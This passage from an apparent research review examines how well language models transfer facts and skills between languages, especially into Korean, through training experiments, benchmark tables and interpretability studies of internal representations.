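English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and subject matter, so a low score alone doesn't show which difference blocks the facts. Gaber and colleagues removed nearly all the differences by training models on two copies of English. Their tokenizer had 65,536 numbered tokens, and for the second copy they added 65,536 to every number. If "spice" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 66,036 in the second. The numbers are only labels, so the copies act as two languages with identical grammar and the same kinds of content but no shared tokens.

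The equivalence score was effectively zero at both 360 million parameters (−2.6%) and 7 billion (−1.5%). It was −0.1% even when the two copies came from the same documents.

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. In the small model each list has 960 numbers. After training, the embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall arrangement, but the two versions of a word were no closer to each other than unrelated words. The model had in effect learned English twice. To see how much connection it needed, the team forced the two versions of each token to share part of their embeddings:

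| Share of each embedding tied | Equivalence score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |

Sharing only the most common 2% of tokens, which make up half of running text, was also effective and gave 59.9%. Starting the two versions with identical embeddings and letting them diverge during training gave 78.6%.

Howe and Wingate (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. Their small models kept languages almost entirely separate early in training, and artificially generated translations could fail to connect the languages.

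The cloned-English result shows that separate tokens are enough to block the transfer of facts. Gaber and colleagues also claim that separate tokens "gate" the sharing of knowledge between real languages, but their results only partly support this. When they mixed words from both copies within the same documents, the score for cloned English rose to 71.8%. The same kind of mixing for English and Arabic gave 2.2%. Something besides separate tokens must therefore also limit transfer between English and Arabic, perhaps that words in two real languages rarely match one to one.

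Real languages also share some tokens, unlike the cloned languages. Korean web pages are full of digits, English abbreviations and brand names in Latin letters, which might help a model connect Korean to English. Nobody has published the equivalence score for English and Korean, so this is a guess.

### Remedies that work on single words

If separate tokens are part of the problem, a developer could represent both languages with the same tokens. Gaber and colleagues replaced every Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". When several Arabic words had the same English equivalent, they added a number, as in "dog1", so that a program could turn the text back into Arabic. Users would never need to see the English version.

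| Languages and model size | Original script | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The meanings have to match for this to work. With a shuffled dictionary, which gave each Arabic word the wrong English equivalent, the score for English and Arabic was 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3%. Romanized text did produce gains in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, but those experiments paired related languages, which share many words that romanization reveals.

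Even after word-by-word translation, a mention of a fact in another language helped the model recall it much less than a mention in the same language. The gain was also smaller from English to Arabic (7.3%) than from Arabic to English (17.9%), though English to Arabic is the direction that matters most to developers outside the English-speaking world. The translated Arabic took 30% more tokens than the original, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use.

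How big the improvement looks depends on the formula. Each new mention of a fact teaches less than the one before, which a straight line ignores. Gaber and colleagues also tried a formula with diminishing returns:

accuracy = a · ln(N_native + α · N_foreign + 1) + b

Here α is the number of native mentions that one foreign mention is worth. This curve fits the data better than the straight line, but its α for English and Arabic is only 0.15% in the original script and 0.49% after word-by-word translation. At 0.49%, 1,000 foreign mentions are worth about five native ones. Because the first few mentions add the most accuracy, those five would still produce about a quarter of the gain from 1,000 native mentions (ln 5.9 divided by ln 1,001). The team prefers the straight line because the curve's three constants can compensate for one another, which makes α hard to estimate. Under both formulas,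 foreign mentions are worth more after word-by-word translation than in the original script.

In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) replaced random words in English training text with translations from Wiktionary, so that a recipe might read "Add der tomatoes und a Tasse". The other language supplied only about 350 million tokens, 2.5% of the training mixture. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average scores on tests in German, French, Chinese and Hindi rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while English scores fell by 1.3 to 3.5.

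Changing only the scientific part of the English text, about 4.5% of it, hurt performance in English much less but also gave smaller average gains, and none in Hindi. In German, the altered text halved the training needed to match the ordinary mixture on a school science test. Results were mixed for four languages that actually have little text, and the Amharic models did best with no English.

These are ordinary benchmarks translated from English, and the researchers didn't track which facts the model had read in which language. The extra point could come from facts that transferred between languages or simply from a better German vocabulary. Word mixing barely helped in the English–Arabic experiment, so it is doubtful that the method helps with individual facts. However, that experiment used equal amounts of text in both languages, so it tested a different situation.

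### Larger models

The largest model tested with invented facts had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 60 times as many tokens, and the strongest commercial models were probably trained on even more. Such models also go through post-training, which may teach them to recall facts that a model can't recall after pretraining alone.

The best evidence on larger models comes from *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026). The paper tested five open reasoning models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a similar set of questions about local facts in 31 languages. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the source language, in a regression that adjusted for the model, the difficulty of each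 source language's questions and the model's reading comprehension in the language of the question. Being in the same language or language family made no further detectable difference.

For Korean this is bad news, because every fact that crosses into or out of it has to cross scripts.

The models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, so part of the difficulty may be identifying which person or place a respelled name refers to. To test this, the researchers began the model's reasoning with the name in its original spelling. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions that crossed scripts and stayed at 32.7% on the others, closing over a third of the gap. Ambiguous translations of obscure names may explain some of the remaining gap. All five models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

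Gemini 2.0 Pro's 65% on ECLeKTic can be consistent with equivalence scores of a few per cent because the two measure different things. The equivalence score is the value of one more mention in a foreign language, relative to a native one. ECLeKTic's transfer score is the share of known facts that a model can also produce in another language. If a foreign mention is worth 1% of a native one, a fact with 10,000 German mentions counts as having 100 Korean ones, and 100 mentions were enough for the small models to learn a good deal about Arqous. A large model could therefore answer many questions across languages even if it shares facts very inefficiently. This is conjecture, since nobody knows how often the ECLeKTic facts occur in any model's training text.

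The invented-fact, Persian and biomedical experiments all let the model choose from a few options, so they may overstate how much a small model could recall unaided.

### Why skills may cross more easily than facts

Goldman and colleagues distinguish the transfer of knowledge from the transfer of skills, such as learning to summarise in English and then being able to do it in Korean. A model can transfer one well and the other poorly. Experiments by Sedova and colleagues, separate from their word substitutions, illustrate this. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on the 345 million German tokens averaged 35.7% on the German tests, which cover reading, common sense and school science. Adding ordinary English text raised the average to 43.5%, close to the 45.3% of a model trained on plenty of German. French and Chinese scores also rose substantially, but Hindi barely improved. Some of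 the gain may come from less repetition of the same small body of German text during training.

Models may transfer skills better than facts because English text repeats skills far more often, though this is conjecture. Suppose an English example helps a model in Korean 1% as much as a Korean example does, for both skills and facts. Ten million worked algebra problems in English would then count as 100,000 in Korean, which is plenty. A Korean building regulation that English pages mention 50 times would count as half a mention in Korean.

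Another conjecture is that skills transfer between languages better than facts do. Algebra uses the same digits and symbols in Korean as in English, whereas a fact about a person depends on a name that looks different in the two scripts. Nobody has measured an equivalence score for a skill, so there isn't yet enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

Training on Korean text could raise scores even on questions that have nothing to do with Korea. Four-fifths of KMMLU's questions need no facts about Korea, but many of them need other facts, such as the properties of a metal or the name of a disease. A model that has read such a fact mostly in English may be unable to recall it when asked in Korean, and training on a Korean textbook would then help.

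## Adding target-language text to an English-trained model

Researchers can measure fairly directly what Korean text adds by giving a model the same tests before and after continued pretraining in Korean. Both versions share their design and early training, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between models from different developers.

Adding Korean text tends to raise scores most on tests of Korean culture and translation into Korean, and less on professional exams. It usually makes the model somewhat worse in English. Studies disagree about how much it helps with academic subjects and with mathematics posed in Korean.

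Yi-Ko, an early Korean example now mainly of historical interest, is Yi-34B trained further on Korean text. Son and colleagues reported that it gained 6.6 points on KMMLU. After allowing for blind guesses, this means the share of questions the model could answer rose from 25% to 34%.

### The usual steps

Developers often begin with the vocabulary. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *HanjaBridge* that a multilingual tokenizer can split 입덧, the Korean word for morning sickness, into pieces that mean "mouth" and roughly "layer". Adding common Korean words as single tokens avoids such splits and reduces the number of tokens in a text. In one of their tests, the average question shrank from 103 tokens to 92.

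New Korean tokens added to a model's vocabulary don't have useful embeddings until training has adjusted them, so the model's Korean can get worse before it gets better. This is probably one reason why an early drop is common. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training*, saw no such drop in six languages, including Korean. Their earliest saved versions already beat the original model. They added no Korean tokens to the vocabulary, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

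Adding more Korean tokens to a model's vocabulary does not always improve its Korean, because the model gets little training on rare tokens. For its *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Trillion Labs trained 1.8-billion-parameter models with different numbers of Korean tokens. Korean scores were highest with between 1,500 and 5,000 tokens. The company chose 24,552 for its larger final model, partly because this made the model over 35% faster in Korean.

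Developers next choose how much English to mix in, because training on one language can overwrite what a model learned from another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some use equal amounts of Korean and English, and others use nine times as much Korean as English. Choi and colleagues used only Korean text and protected the model from forgetting by distillation. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the new version when its internal representation of a word drifted from the copy's.

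### Scores before and after

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2, a model trained mainly on English and Chinese. They continued training one copy on Korean text and another on equal amounts of Korean and English. A third copy followed a code-switching curriculum, based on the way language learners mix languages. It trained first on sentences that mix Korean and English words, then on passages that alternate between Korean and English sentences, and finally on ordinary text in each language. Each stage had a billion tokens.

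| Test | Original | Korean text | Korean and English text | Code-switching curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (Korean exams) | 46.5 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| CLIcK (Korean culture and language) | 44.2 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 64.6 |
| HAE-RAE Bench (Korean knowledge and reading) | 60.8 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Translation into Korean | 70.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Translation into English | 75.4 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
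| MMLU (English exams) | 70.3 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K (English arithmetic) | 62.3 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

Training on ordinary Korean text raised the CLIcK score by 8.5 points and the HAE-RAE Bench score by 11, but the KMMLU score by only 3.8. It improved translation into Korean far more than translation out of it, much as one would expect from Saito and colleagues' Japanese factor. Training on Korean text alone lowered the MMLU score by 7.5 points, and mixing in English text halved that drop.

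The curriculum added another 4.3 points on KMMLU and 9.5 on CLIcK, compared with ordinary text in both languages. Yoo and colleagues tested its parts separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Sentences mixing words from the two languages raised KMMLU from 27.9% to 37.8% on their own, while ordinary text in both languages reached only 29.0%. The order of the stages mattered little, since the same material scored 38.5% in random order and 39.1% in the full curriculum. The gain from mixed sentences is much larger than the one-point gains Sedova and colleagues got by replacing words in English pretraining text. However, GPT-4o wrote the mixed sentences from pairs of translated sentences, so part of the gain may come from better text.

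Yoo and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU questions in both English and Korean. Comparing the scores helps show whether the model had learned new facts or had become able to use, in Korean, facts it had already learned.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Original | Korean and English text | Code-switching curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both languages | 41.6% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
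| Only in English | 26.7% | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Only in Korean | 19.4% | 20.7% | 20.1% |
| In neither | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

The rows add up to 68.3% correct in English and 61.0% in Korean for the original model. After the curriculum, it got 67.0% right in English and 66.5% in Korean. The share of questions it answered correctly in at least one language stayed at about 87%. Lucky guesses inflate that share, but should do so by a similar amount before and after. Most likely, the model learned few new academic facts and became better at using in Korean what it already knew in English.

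Results in mathematics are similar. In another experiment, training a small Qwen 2.5 model on ordinary Korean and English text raised its score on Korean word problems from 33.2% to 38.1%, while its score on English ones fell from 68.5% to 65.4%. Since the English score fell, the model probably did not become better at reasoning, and the Korean gain most likely comes from understanding the questions better.

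Wu and colleagues found less benefit for mathematics. They continued training Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles in one target language and the English articles on the same subjects. In one version, the two articles were separate documents. In the other, the English article came directly before its counterpart, so the model could use it as context when predicting the target-language text. The scores are averages over Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

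| Task in the target language | Original | Separate articles | Paired articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 56.2 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 57.5 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the likely next event | 35.3 | 36.7 | 39.7 |
| Academic exams (translated MMLU) | 40.1 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Translation from English | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Mathematics | 38.0 | 37.0 | 39.7 |

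Scores rose most on tasks that depend on understanding a passage. The changes in mathematics were small enough to be due to chance. English scores did not change significantly for the models trained on Wikipedia, perhaps because at least half of the text was English. For Korean, the paired articles raised the average over all tasks from 43.8 to 46.9, with only 370 million tokens of Korean text.

### A relative gain of 21%

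HanjaBridge, by Choi and colleagues, addresses an ambiguity particular to Korean. About 57% of Korean words come from Chinese, and many of them sound and look alike in Hangul, the Korean alphabet. For example, 의사 (*uisa*) can mean a doctor, an intention, a patriot or a deliberation, each written differently in Chinese characters (*hanja* in Korean). During training, HanjaBridge adds up to eight possible hanja spellings after each ambiguous word, and the model has to work out from the context which one fits. The benefit remains when the characters are absent, so users don't need to type them.

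The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. KoBEST tests general understanding of Korean and is much easier than KoBALT.

| Test | Original | Ordinary Korean text | HanjaBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoBEST | 51.1 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| KoBALT | 11.9 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| Four English tests | 69.8 | 65.0 | 67.9 |

The paper's headline result is a 21% relative improvement on KoBALT, from 11.9% to 14.4%. Both scores are averages over five areas of very different sizes. The scores in each area are consistent with a 700-question test on which the original model got about 94 questions right and HanjaBridge about 105, and a difference of about 11 answers is weak evidence of a better grasp of Korean.

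The gain on KoBEST is larger but uneven. With ordinary Korean text, scores rose from 54% to 72% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 42% to 59% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both tasks have only two possible answers, and the original model did no better, or barely better, than guessing. Scores barely changed on picking a likely cause or effect and on picking the next event in a story. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from learning how to answer such questions in Korean.

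Training on ordinary Korean text also seems to have weakened a link between Korean and Chinese that the model already had. Choi and colleagues tested whether the model could choose the right Chinese characters for an ambiguous Korean word. The original model was correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% after training on Korean alone and 56.8% after training with HanjaBridge. An English test would not detect this kind of interference.

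### 194 billion tokens

The experiments so far added at most a few billion tokens or used very small models. In *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), the Korean AI company Moreh trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 194 billion additional tokens, nine-tenths of them Korean. The resulting model, Llama-3-Motif, scored 64.7% on KMMLU. The chat version of the original Llama scored 54.5%, a figure Moreh took from a community report.

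A ten-point gain is large, but the Korean text may not account for all of it, because Moreh also enlarged the model to 102 billion parameters before the extra training and did its own post-training afterwards. Moreh published no English scores, so it is unclear whether the model got worse at English.

Moreh's comparison table also suggests that high Korean scores may come from general improvement between model generations. Qwen1.5, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters, scored 52.6% on KMMLU, and the chat version of its same-sized successor, Qwen2, scored 64.1%. That gain is about as large as the one Moreh achieved with 175 billion tokens of Korean. Qwen2 may well have been trained on more Korean text than Qwen1.5, but it was not developed specifically for Korean.

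### Questions about the region and about the world

KMMLU totals mix local and general questions, but *BertaQA* (2024) separates them for Basque, with one set of trivia about the Basque Country and another of worldwide interest. It compares Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining in Basque. Latxa did better on the local questions and Llama 2 on the global ones, though the trade-off varied by subject. On Basque language and literature, Latxa did very well on both kinds and equalled the best commercial models of the time on the local questions.

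A newer result makes the gain in local knowledge look less dependable. Zhang and colleagues compared five models, each fine-tuned for one language, with the average of general models in that language. All five had a smaller disadvantage relative to English on questions without local content. The extra benefit of asking about local facts in the local language was larger for the Greek and Polish models but slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Fine-tuning uses much less text than continued pretraining, which could explain why it improved proficiency more reliably than knowledge. The baseline is an average of other models rather than each model's own starting point.

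Nobody seems to have published a study that tests a model before and after Korean training and scores Korea-specific questions separately. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark with images, separates these questions from the rest, but it compares only finished models. Most open multilingual models do worse on the Korea-specific part than on the rest, even after an adjustment for subject. A small HyperCLOVA X model did 5.2 points better on it, while VARCO-VISION did 4.2 points worse, although both come from Korean developers.

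Facts that a model learns this way may also be usable only in Korean. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), continued pretraining on Korean text about Korea did not help the model answer in English. When the researchers added English translations of the text, English accuracy rose by 1.8% and Korean accuracy fell by 1.3%.

### Learning both languages from the start

A developer can instead mix Korean into pretraining from the start. This avoids the early drop and much of the forgetting, but it takes far more compute. Longpre and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch overtake adapted ones only after well over 100 billion tokens.

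A team at the Korean universities KAIST and SeoulTech added Korean text to an English-trained model with 10.8 billion parameters, *KORMo* (2025), and published its scores after each training stage. About 5% of the training text was Korean, and other language models had written over two-thirds of that Korean text. The second stage had 1.8 trillion tokens, of which 0.1 trillion were Korean, nearly all machine-written from English sources. A short stage of 10 billion tokens followed, to prepare the model for long documents. About 30% of those tokens were Korean, mostly from books and web pages. The table compares the changes in score with those that Yoo and colleagues got from ordinary Korean text.

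| Test | Korean text added to Qwen 2 | KORMo, second stage | KORMo, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | +3.8 | +9.9 | −1.5 |
| CLIcK | +8.5 | +3.6 | +4.2 |
| HAE-RAE Bench | +11.0 | +3.5 | +3.9 |
| MMLU (English) | −7.5 | +8.5 | −1.7 |

About 3 billion Korean tokens, in a stage of 10 billion, raised scores on tests of Korean culture as much as the entire second stage of 1.8 trillion tokens. The second stage raised exam scores much more than the smaller stage did, and it raised the score on a Korean medical test from 52.8% to 72.9%. Longer documents may have helped with the reading questions, so the books may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the table is consistent with Korean exam scores depending on general knowledge, and culture scores depending on text by people writing about Korea.

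Trillion-7B, described in *Trillion 7B Technical Report*, relied more heavily on English. Of its 2 trillion training tokens, 85% were English and about 10% were Korean. Trillion Labs placed documents in different languages side by side and let the model attend from one to the other, which is close to Wu and colleagues' paired articles. Of the MMLU questions Trillion-7B answered correctly in English, it also answered 77.5% correctly in Korean translation. The figure was 67.7% for Llama 3.1 and 77.4% for Qwen 2.5, which did not use this method but was trained on over eight times as many tokens. Trillion Labs presents its result as a matter of efficiency, which seems fair.

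Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) went to the opposite extreme in *Dango*, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Japanese with almost no English. They first removed documents and lines that contained much English. This filter was necessary because a model trained on the unfiltered "Japanese" collection reached 91.7% on English grammar pairs, where guessing gives 50%, while Dango stayed near 65%.

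They compared Dango with a multilingual model of the same size and design, trained on the same number of tokens. Roughly half of the multilingual model's training text was English, so it saw at most about half as much Japanese. It still scored 2.9 points higher than Dango on a set of Japanese tasks that excluded mathematics and programming. The two scored about the same on Japanese grammar, where Dango led only early in training. At this size, then, replacing half of the Japanese with other text did not visibly lower performance in Japanese. The filter might have hurt Dango's scores, since it also removed 68% of the documents from a database of research projects.

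Matta and colleagues then gave Dango about 9,000 short English lessons with explanations in Japanese. It learned to produce understandable translations of simple sentences, with mistakes typical of Japanese learners, such as missing articles. After the lessons, they tested only its English and its translation, so the results don't show whether learning English helped or harmed its Japanese.

### What changes along with the language

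Even with a good baseline, continued pretraining doesn't isolate the effect of the target language, because adding Korean text, for example, also changes the subjects the model reads about and the quality of the writing. Moreh credits its KMMLU score largely to the many Korean patents, academic papers and research reports in its data. Such material helps with an engineering exam, whatever language it is written in. If Moreh had added 175 billion tokens of English patents and papers instead, the Korean score might have risen too, though probably by less.

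The quality of the target-language text alone can make a noticeable difference. Trillion Labs trained two small models that differed only in their Korean text, one with all the documents and one with the better half. The model trained on the better half scored 67.1% on a Korean test of cause and effect, compared with 61.6% for the other. It also scored higher on an English test of choosing the next event, 44.0% compared with 39.9%, although the English training text was the same. Either better Korean text helped with English, or two training runs can differ by several points by chance. Both possibilities make it hard to interpret a gain of three or four points from a single run.

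In one attempt at the second stage, the *KORMo* team used a single model and a single kind of prompt to generate all the machine-written Korean. Scores fell in both languages, and Korean dropped back to the level of early training. When the team used several models and more varied prompts, still in Korean, scores rose in both languages.

Wu and colleagues' experiment is one of the few that hold the text fixed, with the same articles in both versions. Placing each English article before its counterpart raised the average gain across tasks from 1.9 points to 3.4, so the arrangement added almost as much as the text itself. Isolating the effect of the language would require training one copy of a model on Korean documents and another on English translations of the same documents, then testing both in Korean, which none of these studies does.

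## What happens inside a model when it works in another language

The training experiments, which compare a model's training text with its answers, suggest that skills pass between languages more easily than facts, but they don't show why. Other researchers have looked at the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to find out whether it handles each language separately or converts them all into a common form.

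A language model is a stack of layers, 32 to 80 of them in the Llama-2 family. Each token enters as a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer adds an update to those numbers, drawing on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. A token's list at any point in the stack is called its internal state.

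### Three stages

Most of the evidence fits a three-stage account. Early layers turn words into representations of meaning that depend little on the language, middle layers do most of the processing on those representations, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language.

The Korean prompt '작다'의 반대말은 ' means "The opposite of 'small' is" and ends with an open quotation mark, so the right continuation is 크다 ("big"). The tokenizer may have split 반대말 ("antonym") into 반대 ("opposite") and 말 ("word"), in which case the early layers first have to join the pieces. These layers then produce much the same activity as the English words "small" and "opposite" would, along with some activity that marks the text as Korean. In the middle layers, "small" and "opposite" together produce a representation of largeness that is not yet a word in any language. The late layers combine this representation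 with the activity marking Korean and give a high probability to the first token of 크다.

This trace is an illustration. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) followed the same question through a model in English, French and Chinese, and Korean presumably works similarly.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The account grew largely out of *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2, a model trained mostly on English text. The prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate.

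To see what the model was doing along the way, they used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Normally a model scores each token t by multiplying the final state h by a list of numbers for that token:

z_t = u_t · h

The higher the score, the more probable the token. The logit lens applies the same formula to the state after any earlier layer.

In the first 40 of the largest Llama-2's 80 layers, the lens gave every token about the same probability. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely token was usually the English word, "flower". The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The results were similar for the smaller models and for a task in which the model had to fill in a missing word.

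Wendler and colleagues rejected the tempting conclusion that the model translates into English, works in English and translates back. A small example shows why. Suppose a state has only three numbers, one for meaning, one for language and one for everything else. Let the list for "big" be (2, 1, 0) and the list for 크 be (1, −2, 0). A middle-layer state of (3, 0, 5) gives "big" a score of 6 and 크 a score of 3. If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "big" a probability of about 95%, although the state's language number is zero. When the late layers change the state to (3, −3, 5), the scores become 3 and 9, so the Korean word now has the higher score.

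In this example, "big" scores highest in the middle because its list contains more of the meaning direction, which could easily happen in a model trained on far more English. The third number never affects the score, so the lens can't detect whatever it stands for. In the real model, the middle states lay mostly in directions the lens can't detect. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

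The logit lens also can't show cause. A state may resemble "flower" without the model using that resemblance to find the Chinese word.

### Swapping internal states between prompts

To test whether an internal state affects a model's answer, researchers copy the state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the 32-layer Llama-2 one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

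| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The model had therefore settled on the output language before it settled on the concept, and the researchers could change one without the other.

That result could also occur if the model had a separate version of "book" for each language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" across several prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average. Averaging separate versions should produce something unusable, whereas averaging states that share a common part should preserve that part and weaken the rest. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than it had translated a concept taken from a single language, and several other models showed the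 same improvement. In a further test, the model wrote good English definitions from states averaged over Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean words.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to 26 versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saved during its training. Shared concepts appeared early and became more precise. How well a language connected to them depended on its share of the training text. The model mostly failed to translate Welsh and Swahili, which its developers had left out of that text.

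Native speakers also checked the translations, and some of the improvement did not reflect better translation. For example, the French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Inserting an average over many languages changed the answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", because few other languages use one word for both. The method can therefore exaggerate how well a model normally finds the shared meaning. It also uses single nouns and very simple prompts, so it shows that a model can use a shared representation, but not how often it does so on an exam.

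### The opposite of "small" in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in late 2024. They trained a second, more interpretable model to imitate parts of it. The second model uses 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as smallness. The researchers could then trace which features led to an answer.

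When the model was asked for the opposite of "small", 20 of the 27 features the team had classed as multilingual were active in all three languages. The team then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. Swapping "small" for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and swapping the features that mark the language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap took about four times the features' normal strength to work, so these are rather forceful interventions.

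To find out how general this was, the team ran paragraphs and their translations through the model and calculated

overlap = features active in both languages / features active in either.

If a paragraph activates 300 features in English and 300 in French, and 200 of them are shared, there are 400 distinct features and the overlap is 200/400, or 50%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference between the two models was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

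This matters for Korean because it has its own script. If the pattern holds there, larger models should be better at applying what they learned from English to Korean. Longpre and colleagues' finding that interference shrinks as models grow is consistent with this. But the comparison involves only two models, which may differ in more than size.

The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They are good evidence that shared processing exists in a commercial model, but weak evidence of how common it is.

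### English, or something that leans towards English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared middle layers are centred on English. They used the logit lens on whole sentences that four models wrote, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. When the models wrote Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained for 23 languages. It happened mostly with nouns and verbs. Words such as "the" and "of" seldom passed through English in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23.

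They also have causal evidence from steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between two internal states, such as the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". Adding it while the model writes pushes the text towards love. Steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in, even when that language was French or Mandarin. They argue that the vector's source language wouldn't matter if the model's middle layers were language-neutral.

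English might be a better source of steering vectors even if the model's internal space is language-neutral, because a model trained mostly on English could have sharper representations of English sentences. The steering vectors from different languages were also fairly similar to one another, as one would expect if they shared a common part.

One result suggests that a model's middle layers are more language-neutral. Körner and colleagues compared the model's internal states for English words with states averaged over other languages. When the model had to answer in Russian or Chinese, the non-English averages worked as well as the English states or better. Averaging gives them some advantage because it cancels out the quirks of single languages, but the result does show that the model can reach the shared concepts without English.

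Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, went further and trained models with different amounts of English. Their 12-layer models learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text. One more model saw no English at all. To measure how multilingual a feature was, they used

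H = −Σ p_l · ln(p_l) / ln 5,

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one that responds only to Arabic scores 0. Scores rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end in every 12-layer model, including the one without English. Models with only four layers showed no such pattern.

So English isn't needed for a shared space to form in the middle layers. But as the share of English in training grew, the overlap between the features for other languages and those for English rose from 77% to 84%, which suggests that the dominant language shapes the shared space. These models have only 178 million parameters, so the results can't settle how strongly a commercial model leans towards English.

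Other languages also influence how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares bilingual models with models trained only on English. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual and English-only models differed more in where they placed English concepts than two English-only models with different random starts did. For instance, where a model places "wedding dress" between red and white can depend on its second language.

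A middle position therefore fits best, close to that of Wendler and colleagues and of Lindsey and colleagues: the models share concepts across languages, and in English-dominant models those concepts connect most directly to English words. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output, which other languages have to override. (Models that use tools also translate tasks into English and plan in it openly, as *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found, but that concerns the text they write.)

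Korean may be less well connected to the shared space than most widely spoken languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully join that space even in the middle layers. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, so their work doesn't show how a model represents concepts that barely exist in English, such as *jeonse*, a Korean lease in which the tenant pays a large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent.

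### Switching off Korean neurons

Each layer is made up of small units called neurons. Researchers can measure how important a neuron is for a given text by setting it to zero and seeing how much the layer's output changes. Earlier studies found that the neurons most important for a particular language are concentrated in the first and last layers, as the three-stage account predicts.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, used this method to study mathematics in Korean. Their main task was self-correction, in which a model receives a problem with the beginning of a wrong solution and has to detect the mistake. In one problem, Bruno wants two and a half dozen pens, which is 2.5 × 12 = 30. The wrong solution adds 24 for two dozen and 18 for one and a half dozen, making 42.

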